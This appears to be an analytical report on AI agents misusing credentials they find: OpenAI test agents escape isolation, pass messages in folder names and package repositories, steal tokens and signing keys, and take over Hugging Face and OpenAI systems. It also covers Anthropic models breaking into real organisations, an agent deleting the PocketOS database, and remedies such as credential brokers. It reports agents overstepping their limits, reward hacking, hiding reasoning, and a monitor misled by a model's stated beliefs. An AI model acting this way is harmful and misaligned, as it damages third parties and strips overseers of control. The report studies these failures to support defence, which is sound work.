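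At first this seemed to work, and three attempts to reach outside addresses that day failed. But an agent reached the public internet on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Agents had found another previously unknown flaw. They had also found a new way to leave messages, in folder names, through a part of the server that required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

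On 9 July, the server issued access tokens, valid for a year, to agents that had not logged in. The agents tried to use these tokens to gain administrator access but failed.

Removing the shared credential closed the route from it to administrator rights, but removing a credential restricts an agent only if the service refuses callers without one. An analyst working out an agent's effective access would have to start with every service that accepts anonymous requests, before counting any credentials. On the rebuilt server, the limits on access and the separation between runs both failed again within two days.

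The agents also had a head start because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. Some of what staff removed in July had already influenced the model.

### Fourteen exposed user tokens

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board, where agents in later tests could find them. An agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, and on 26 May other agents found six more and used them to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

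The agents also found a credential in a public archive of leaked text. It was for an account at another organisation, which OpenAI does not name, and the agents used that account from 9 to 13 July to store files and more credentials.

None of these credentials would have appeared in an inventory of OpenAI's own secrets, because other organisations had issued them to other people. An agent with internet access effectively has access to every working secret left in public, and GitGuardian's retests suggest that many leaked secrets keep working for years. A developer can't fix other people's credential hygiene, so in this respect the assumption of limited access depended entirely on network isolation. Once that isolation failed, nobody could have listed all the systems the agents could reach.

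Revoking all 14 tokens might only have slowed the agents down. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems through uploaded datasets, and anyone can register with the site and upload one.

### Secrets and grants inside Hugging Face

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's production servers to return secrets from its environment variables. The agent had not yet run any commands on that server. Twenty-six minutes later, the credentials were on the message board. One of them was a static password for an internal database, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by the security vendor Delinea. An agent later used the password to log in to the database.

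That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on a production worker, one of the servers that process datasets, and they eventually did so on 41 workers. In less than 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that Hugging Face manages together). trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* observes that after the first foothold, nearly every step used a credential the systems were built to accept or a permission someone had already granted.

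For example, as soon as the agents' software started on a new worker, it collected temporary machine credentials from the metadata service, which gives them to any program on the machine. Hugging Face has since blocked its workloads from reaching that service.

Overly broad permissions did more damage. A storage component's service account had permission to create workloads anywhere in its cluster. An agent asked the cluster for that account's tokens, received ones valid for 24 hours, and used the permission to take full control of a machine. The tokens were short-lived compared with a stored password, but they lasted almost twice as long as the agents needed to take over several clusters.

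An agent then read a stored object containing 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as writing that everything afterwards in the intrusion resulted from that object. One key let the agents enrol devices in the company's private network, which they did 181 times. Another belonged to an internal connector. Hugging Face had used that key across its clusters and given it full administrator rights, and an agent used it to gain control of two clusters within a second.

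The agents downloaded four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and used it to forge others. Sources differ on what the agents accessed with the forged tokens. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's timeline, writes that investigators saw the agents use them only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using a forged token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account.

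Once OpenAI's models could reach Hugging Face's systems, any control argument based on limited access depended on how Hugging Face stored its keys, though the company had no part in such arguments. The separation between runs failed here too. For example, a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a private dataset, without having to break in itself.

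### The signing key of 13 July

On 13 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to run code on OpenAI's package server and took the key that signs its administrator tokens. They forged a token with the key, and the server accepted it. Within half an hour they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

Six days later, agents from a different unreleased model found the key, along with code for forging tokens, where earlier agents had left them in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. The later agents created a new administrator credential for themselves. OpenAI points out that agents able to do this did not need to maintain a hidden foothold in the server.

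The assumption that runs were separate had now failed both across time and across models. A test of one model left behind something that changed what another model could do, and a red team that examined only the second model would have missed it.

The assumption that shutdown would work also failed. Even if OpenAI had ended every run on 13 July, the key would have remained valid, as the key stolen from Microsoft did for years after its planned retirement. Replacing the key would have made the copy useless, but OpenAI did not know about the theft until it investigated the alert of 19 July.

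Replacing a signing key may not take effect everywhere at once. According to trackr.live's discussion of the key that Hugging Face replaced, each service keeps trusting the old key until it refreshes its own list of trusted keys. Companies rarely write down how long that takes.

### The 956 secrets

On 19 July, the agents went beyond the package server and used a recently published Linux flaw to take control of the machine it ran on. According to Willison, agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure also collected machine credentials from a metadata service, exploited service accounts with excessive permissions, and became administrators of the cluster.

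On a compromised machine's disk, the agents found tokens for the system that builds and tests OpenAI's software. They also used cloud credentials they had obtained to list and read 956 secrets in OpenAI's secrets manager, including the package server's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors.

A secrets manager should release each secret only to the programs that need it. OpenAI doesn't say how many identities the agents used to read the 956 secrets, but at least some must have had access to far more secrets than a single job requires. Hugging Face had the same weakness on a smaller scale, with 136 keys. Both companies had moved secrets from scattered files into central storage, but anyone who got in could read too much of it.

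Protected oversight failed at this point because the agents held credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no use of these credentials and has not published what they allowed.

OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. Before then, the agents had read the secrets at about 14:43 and created another administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI deleted that account early the next morning.

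Staff also had to do more than stop the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six workloads created by agents, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more version of the model still running.

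OpenAI says that none of this activity contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion or affected customer data. The activity is still arguably the more serious half of the incident for a control argument, because the agents were taking over the developer's own infrastructure.

### Permissions and alerts that held

One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained the machine's temporary credentials. The agent could use them to read information about that machine and its workload, but its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets were denied. The leak did little harm because the credentials had such a narrow scope.

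Other agents on the same kind of worker got much further by using the storage component's account. Narrow scope therefore protects a system only if it applies to every identity an agent can obtain from where it runs.

Hugging Face's cloud permissions also worked. AuthMind, another security vendor, reports that the company's credential store denied 84 operations and that the machine role's policy blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. The agents' own caution may also have limited the damage. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had marked every destructive cloud request as a simulation. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed.

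The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. They modified a private repository and opened a draft change, but nobody merged it and nothing reached users. trackr.live attributes this to a policy on what the company's automated build system may run.

The 19 July alert at OpenAI came from a tool that detected unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to the package server. A package server has a limited job, so calls outside that job stand out. The same calls would probably have been harder to notice if they had come from a service account shared by dozens of programs. Good credential hygiene can therefore make monitoring easier as well as limit access.

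Hugging Face's monitoring partly worked. In its first disclosure, the company credited AI-assisted detection with uncovering the attack. According to trackr.live, it later reported in a timeline that the system had connected the signals but had not raised the alert's priority or paged the on-call team. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

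### Rival explanations

Previously unknown software flaws are an obvious alternative to credentials as an explanation for the incident. Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that JFrog's release notes list eight such flaws credited to OpenAI. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* stresses that agents are already good at finding routes that combine several flaws, and that flaws in the underlying operating system make containers unreliable at isolating programs. Without the flaws in the package server, the agents would still have had a message board, but they could not have used the server to reach the internet in July.

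Flaws explain less of what happened once the agents were inside. Hugging Face's account supports the claim that credentials and permissions determined how far they got. Delinea, which sells products for managing access, counts twelve steps in the Hugging Face intrusion and describes ten of them as reading a credential. This is an overstatement, because Delinea labels only four of the twelve as reads and one as running code. A fully patched package server would probably have prevented the July intrusion, and better-separated credentials would have made it much smaller.

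In its own analysis, OpenAI treats training as an important part of the explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over part of the research model's training.

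The test conditions made the incident worse. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial coding product would have reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

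Training and impossible tasks explain well why the agents tried, but a control argument has to hold even for a misaligned agent. A developer that answers "our next model will be less inclined to do this" has switched from a control argument to a trustworthiness argument.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI missed warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test that was using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, others found that agents had administrator control of the server, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet recognise the importance of the messages between agents.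 It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident an operational security failure rather than a demonstration of AI capability. It argues that OpenAI put models trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code, and let all of them use a shared service with network access. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and calls their abilities a critical shift.

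Horatau is right that the design errors were familiar, but they were much more damaging because the agents could find several new flaws within weeks and pass credentials to one another within minutes. Stopping the test on 27 June would have required less new technology than any of the other missed opportunities. It would have ended that run two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face, although agents in a later test might have found the same routes.

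### Whether monitoring would have been enough

OpenAI also blames gaps in monitoring. Its monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, had mainly covered internal coding and not research tests like this one. The company claims its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

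The timing is plausible. When Hugging Face's server first returned secrets, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents had been reaching the internet for more than three days and using the new message board for about two and a half. OpenAI gives no test results for this claim, but it does report preliminary tests of a different system, which reviews an agent's actions before they happen. OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked.

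An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, the staff who responded to an alert identified the right test but left it running. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

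An hour for notification and review would have been quick enough with a day's warning, but it would be less adequate for an agent that already had a powerful credential. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production secrets were on the message board in less than half an hour, and ending the run that found them would not have revoked them.

### Remedies for credentials

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The security measures are mostly about isolation. OpenAI is cutting outbound network access from its research clusters and requiring high-risk model code to run in virtual machines. It is also restricting or replacing the services that such code can still reach. After the alert of 19 July, it removed the package server from the affected research environment. These changes would have closed the routes that the agents used.

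The plan is far less specific about credentials. OpenAI names least privilege and strong authentication among the security fundamentals that remain vital, and it will monitor identity-related activity across its research environments. But the published plan doesn't set a maximum lifetime for credentials, require each run to have its own, or limit how many secrets one identity may read. It also doesn't describe what has changed in the permissions that exposed the 956 secrets.

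OpenAI may have made such changes without publishing them, and a company has good reasons not to describe its secrets manager in public. But outsiders cannot tell from the plan whether a similar agent would find fewer credentials today. This matters because OpenAI's main recommendation is to use several independent safeguards, and a single credential that gives access to two of them could defeat both.

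Hugging Face said it revoked and replaced the credentials the agents had taken and began replacing others as a precaution. It said it also replaced the stolen signing key, cut off its workloads' access to machine credentials and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters.

### Limits of the evidence

A single incident cannot show how often credential failures happen in AI labs, so there is still no figure for the chance that an infrastructure assumption fails. This incident was also unusual because the agents were taking a hacking test with their filters off, many had impossible tasks, and the most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An ordinary coding agent would be less likely to behave this way.

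These conditions affect how likely an agent is to look for credentials more than what it would find. Turning the filters back on would not have changed the scope of the shared package credential or moved any of the 956 secrets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a commercial model, although it ran without its usual safeguards. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker by reproducing a technique other agents had developed.

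Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, which both have reputations to protect, but they compiled their accounts from different logs and agree on the essentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the incident. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. These matches strongly confirm that the agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials.

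The events inside OpenAI have no such outside check. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the published account is OpenAI's own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by staff of METR and Redwood Research, covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's planned remedies. The accounts of the signing key's reuse on 19 July and the reading of the 956 secrets therefore come only from OpenAI.

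## What AI agents do with credentials they find, and how to keep credentials from them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at almost every stage of their intrusion into Hugging Face, but they were taking a hacking test with their filters off. The danger of leaving a password where a model can find it inside an AI company depends partly on how often the model would use it under other conditions.

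Suppose a company runs its agents a million times a year. In 1% of runs, the agent finds a working credential that nobody meant it to have, and it uses the credential in 1% of those cases. That makes 100 uses a year. Halving either how often agents find credentials or how often they use the ones they find would cut the total to 50. A control argument assumes that the agent is misaligned, however, and such an agent could use all 10,000 credentials it finds, in which case only better hygiene would reduce the total.

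### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for running car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and recent backups in nine seconds. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It then searched unrelated files and found an API token for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

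PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, its founder, Jer Crane, is quoted as saying that Railway had not warned that the token could also delete stored data, and that PocketOS would never have kept it had it known. Because the token was not narrowly scoped or safely stored, a routine task could end in the loss of the database.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how the agent, when asked, listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself, but the token's scope was excessive whether or not the agent's account is accurate. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* reports that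 PocketOS eventually recovered the data and that Railway has since changed its API to prevent similar incidents.

This is one case, but the agent was doing ordinary commercial work, with no instruction to attack anything.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

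All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | Credentials involved | How the model described its target | How the attack ended |
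|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's access credentials, which opened a live database | Part of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Application and infrastructure credentials taken from a real company | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Access tokens and passwords for a neighbouring system | Part of a replica of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
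| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password in a file, which gave administrator access | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

In its July account, Anthropic says its models broke in using basic techniques, exploiting weak passwords, services that required no login and credentials on an exposed debugging page. OpenAI's agents had needed several previously unknown software flaws to get out of their test environment, but once Anthropic's models were online, they needed only ordinary security lapses at outside organisations. The first two organisations Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the intrusions.

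The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. A reliable way to give up is a safeguard, because an agent that cannot stop has more time to find credentials.

Agents can also use credentials left behind by another company's agent. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. Neither lab could have prevented this by separating its own runs from one another.

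### Mistaken belief and deliberate crossing

An agent that wrongly believes it has permission should stop once it learns that it doesn't, but better instructions will not reliably stop an agent that ignores limits it knows about.

In July, Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

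To separate these causes, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate was about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing a long-established business. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

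Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended heavily on whether it had been told that the attack was unauthorised. But it rarely tried to find out, questioning its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted permission, however, it conceded every time that it had none.

Mythos 5 is a more worrying case. At the point where it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the internet was real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when given stronger evidence. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route.

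Reminders of the permitted scope also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a long task may therefore offer little protection by the time an agent finds a password.

There is some evidence that agents cross boundaries deliberately. In its system card for Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Measurements of its internal activity indicate that it recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. However, Anthropic found similar measurements inconclusive when it examined the model's break-in.

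### What the published rates measure

Developers mostly publish rates for broader kinds of misbehaviour, not for the use of found credentials. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may have given the model no reason or opportunity to attack a real system. This rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model uses a credential once it has found one.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitoring of the model in use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can involve more than a thousand. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion were independent, a task with 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one attempt. The true chance is probably lower, because 0.01%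 is an upper limit and such attempts may cluster in a few tasks. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials by inspecting running programs.

Rates are much higher when a model has no legitimate way to finish. Anthropic built simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. The tasks involved ordinary software and data engineering, so the behaviour is not confined to hacking exercises.

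A missing permission or an expired token can make an ordinary task impossible too, as in the PocketOS case. Companies that restrict an agent's credentials therefore need to give it a way to report that it is stuck.

### Whether training removes the problem

Exposed passwords would matter much less if developers could train models not to use credentials they find. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is developing training environments that teach models to stay within their task and permissions even after discovering exposed credentials. The post reports no results from this training.

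OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

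But Socket also points to independent tests, described in OpenAI's system card, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Another model from Astra's family had reused the signing key that earlier agents left behind in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could make remaining failures harder to detect.

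Anthropic has more direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises on respecting boundaries. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, the resulting model scored 2.8 on average. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the midway version scored 5.2.

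A developer can easily lose such gains, as Anthropic did with the same model. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind, but it released a version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It also trained the released version to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The rates for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the simulation was designed to provoke misbehaviour. Still, the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 means that a company can't assume its next model will behave better than its current one, whereas revoking a credential works whichever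 model the company uses.

Training therefore helps reduce how often agents use stray credentials, but it can't replace removing those credentials or keeping agents away from them.

### How a credential broker works

The main design remedy is a credential broker, a program that holds credentials and makes requests on an agent's behalf. The proxies in Anthropic's products are simple examples. For the agent repairing a failing test, a broker could work as follows:

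1. An administrator stores the repository token in the broker, along with the only address to which the broker may send it. The administrator also writes a policy that allows reading one repository.
2. The platform starts the agent's run and gives it an identity that expires when the run ends.
3. The agent asks the broker to read a file. Its request names the repository but contains no repository token.
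4. The broker verifies the run's identity and checks the destination, the action and the file against the policy. It refuses anything the policy does not allow.
5. The broker adds the token and sends the request to the repository server.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, returns the rest to the agent and logs the request under that run's identity.

The broker has to run where the agent can't read its memory or change its policy. The company also needs to block network routes that bypass the broker, because an agent that finds another credential could otherwise use it directly. A broker at Anthropic could not have hidden the credentials in the four incidents, because they belonged to other organisations. Closing the internet connection would have kept the models away from those credentials.

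The policy check should not rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they cover only what their author anticipated. An AI reviewer can judge unfamiliar requests, though less predictably. Anthropic estimates that the AI reviewer in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A company could set the agent's basic permissions with fixed rules and add an AI reviewer as a further check.

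### Hardware-bound keys and an identity for each run

A broker keeps a credential away from the agent, but someone who breaks into the broker may still be able to copy it. Hardware-bound keys prevent this because they stay inside a security chip or a protected part of a processor.

In the *Agent Authenticator* design, each agent has a different key for each service, and a key used in the cloud lasts for only one task. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and includes it in the signature, so the model cannot choose which address is signed. If someone tricks the agent into contacting a fake repository server, the agent has no key that works there.

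Each signature also includes a number that must increase with each new signature. If a service receives a number no higher than the last one it received, it treats the key as copied and revokes it. An agent can delegate work to another agent only with the same permissions or narrower ones.

A company can give each run its own identity even if an outside service issues only one API key. The broker keeps that key and uses a separate identity for each run within its own system. The outside service's logs then show only the broker, so the company depends on the broker's log for a complete record. *Agent Authenticator* proposes signing each log entry and linking it to the one before, so that removing an entry leaves a detectable gap.

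The proposal applies its design to five real incidents. In one, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, partly by launching AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Keys held in hardware would not have been in the files those tools searched. Nobody has fully built the design, so this analysis is not evidence of how well it would work in practice.

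### A test of one broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a working broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. In September 2026, they ran 16 checks from inside the product's sandbox, and all 16 gave the expected security result.

Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding a credential. The researchers found no credential in the environment variables or in the file locations they searched. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. They could not reach either of the two cloud metadata services they tried.

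The checks support the claim that the broker kept credentials out of several obvious places. But Kenney and colleagues chose the checks themselves, and no AI agent tried to defeat the broker. Even if the 16 checks had been a random sample of possible attacks, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The researchers describe the study as a small functional evaluation, not a certification, and recommend testing such a broker against established collections of attacks on agents.

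They also report that one connection was set up to send its key in the wrong part of the request, so the outside service rejected it. No secret leaked, but if such failures happen often, engineers may go back to giving agents the keys directly.

### The confused deputy problem

A broker that never leaks a credential can still misuse it. In the confused deputy problem, a program with broad authority carries out a request for someone who should not have that authority. A broker is at risk because it uses credentials on behalf of agents that don't hold them.

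*Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious message in a public code repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. A broker that allowed the same requests would not have prevented the leak, because the agent could make them without seeing the token. In July 2026, OpenAI's package server acted as a confused deputy when it sent internet requests for agents that had no direct connection.

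In the PocketOS case, a broker would have prevented the database deletion only if its policy blocked such requests, for example by allowing only domain changes. If it had forwarded every request to Railway, the database would have been deleted just as quickly.

Kenney and colleagues scored several risks before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated up to 5. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the score for overly broad permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, though the small reduction for permissions makes sense because a broker does not change what a credential allows.

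The broker therefore needs to check what each run is allowed to do, and the credential should have narrow scope in case that check fails. Checking requests one at a time may not be enough. An agent may have good reasons to read private code and to post public comments, but it can leak the code by doing both. A company could prevent this by never giving one run both permissions.

Kenney and colleagues also recommend human approval for actions such as deleting, publishing and changing permissions. In the *Agent Authenticator* design, a person's own device shows them a summary of the exact action, and their approval covers only that action. Human approval works best for rare actions, since someone who receives a hundred requests a day is unlikely to read them all carefully.

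### The broker as a target

A broker that holds many credentials is also a valuable target. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets stored for applications on its platform and advised affected users to replace theirs. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret. Users still had to treat their secrets as exposed, which creates a lot of work when one store serves many customers. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a single secrets manager in July 2026.

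Companies can limit the damage by running several brokers, each with only the credentials that one group of agents needs. The credentials for monitoring and shutdown should be in a separate system that no agent's broker can reach.

An outage at the broker stops every agent that depends on it. In an emergency, staff can shut down the broker to cut off those agents' access through it, without first finding and replacing each credential. They would still have to stop any jobs the agents had already started elsewhere.

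## What developers' published security frameworks say about credentials

Outsiders usually can't see whether an AI company has put a broker between its agents and its keys, so they have to judge a control argument largely from what the company publishes. The main source is its frontier safety framework, which describes how it will assess severe risks and which protections it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks and found that all except Naver's included measures to protect model weights. METR grouped the contents under nine headings, none of which covers what a developer's own AI can access inside the company.

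### RAND's five security levels

Much of the wording in these frameworks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, graded attackers by their resources, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5).

| Level | Attackers that a company at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
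| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hardening the software that reads them. These rules are sensible for credentials that give access to the weights, but less relevant to a token for the build server or the log storage.

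Anthropic and Google DeepMind later adopted the levels as shorthand for how much security a future model would need, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for the highest level. But each level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop, so outsiders can't tell from a company's SL4 target how long its keys remain valid.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme from weights to the know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal that know-how. A company can't lock it in one place because it is spread across source code, documents, internal messages and people's heads. Internal AI agents often need to read the same material to complete their tasks.

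### OpenAI's description from 2024

The most specific public account of credentials at an AI lab is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024. It describes how the company protected the systems where it trained its models. OpenAI kept credentials in a key management service and allowed only authorised people and programs to retrieve them. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. The company also blocked outbound network traffic except to approved destinations.

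Two years later, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from the company's secrets manager. OpenAI may have changed its systems in the meantime, but it could also have had every mechanism in the 2024 account and still granted permissions that were far too broad. OpenAI's description didn't include the number of secrets a typical identity could read, which outsiders would need to judge how broad the permissions were.

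### What the three developers commit to now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it introduced in May 2025 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's clearest rule about credentials, in its 2025 report on its security protections, covers access to model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. For its other systems, Anthropic lists role-based permissions, hardware keys and session timeouts, but gives no durations. It also acknowledged that it still had exceptions to its controls and planned to reduce them.

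Since then, Anthropic has paid more attention to programs' credentials. In August 2026, it reported that it now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and that it has retired some shared services. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic asks them to keep API keys out of the test environment and to check the configuration before every evaluation, and it follows the same practices itself. The company explained that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of managing access.

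Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it recommends that developers divide up and restrict internal access, review code and monitor what their models do. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models, monitoring and overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It undertakes to keep any protection described in a Risk Report in place or to report noteworthy changes, and this would cover a rule about credentials if a report included one.

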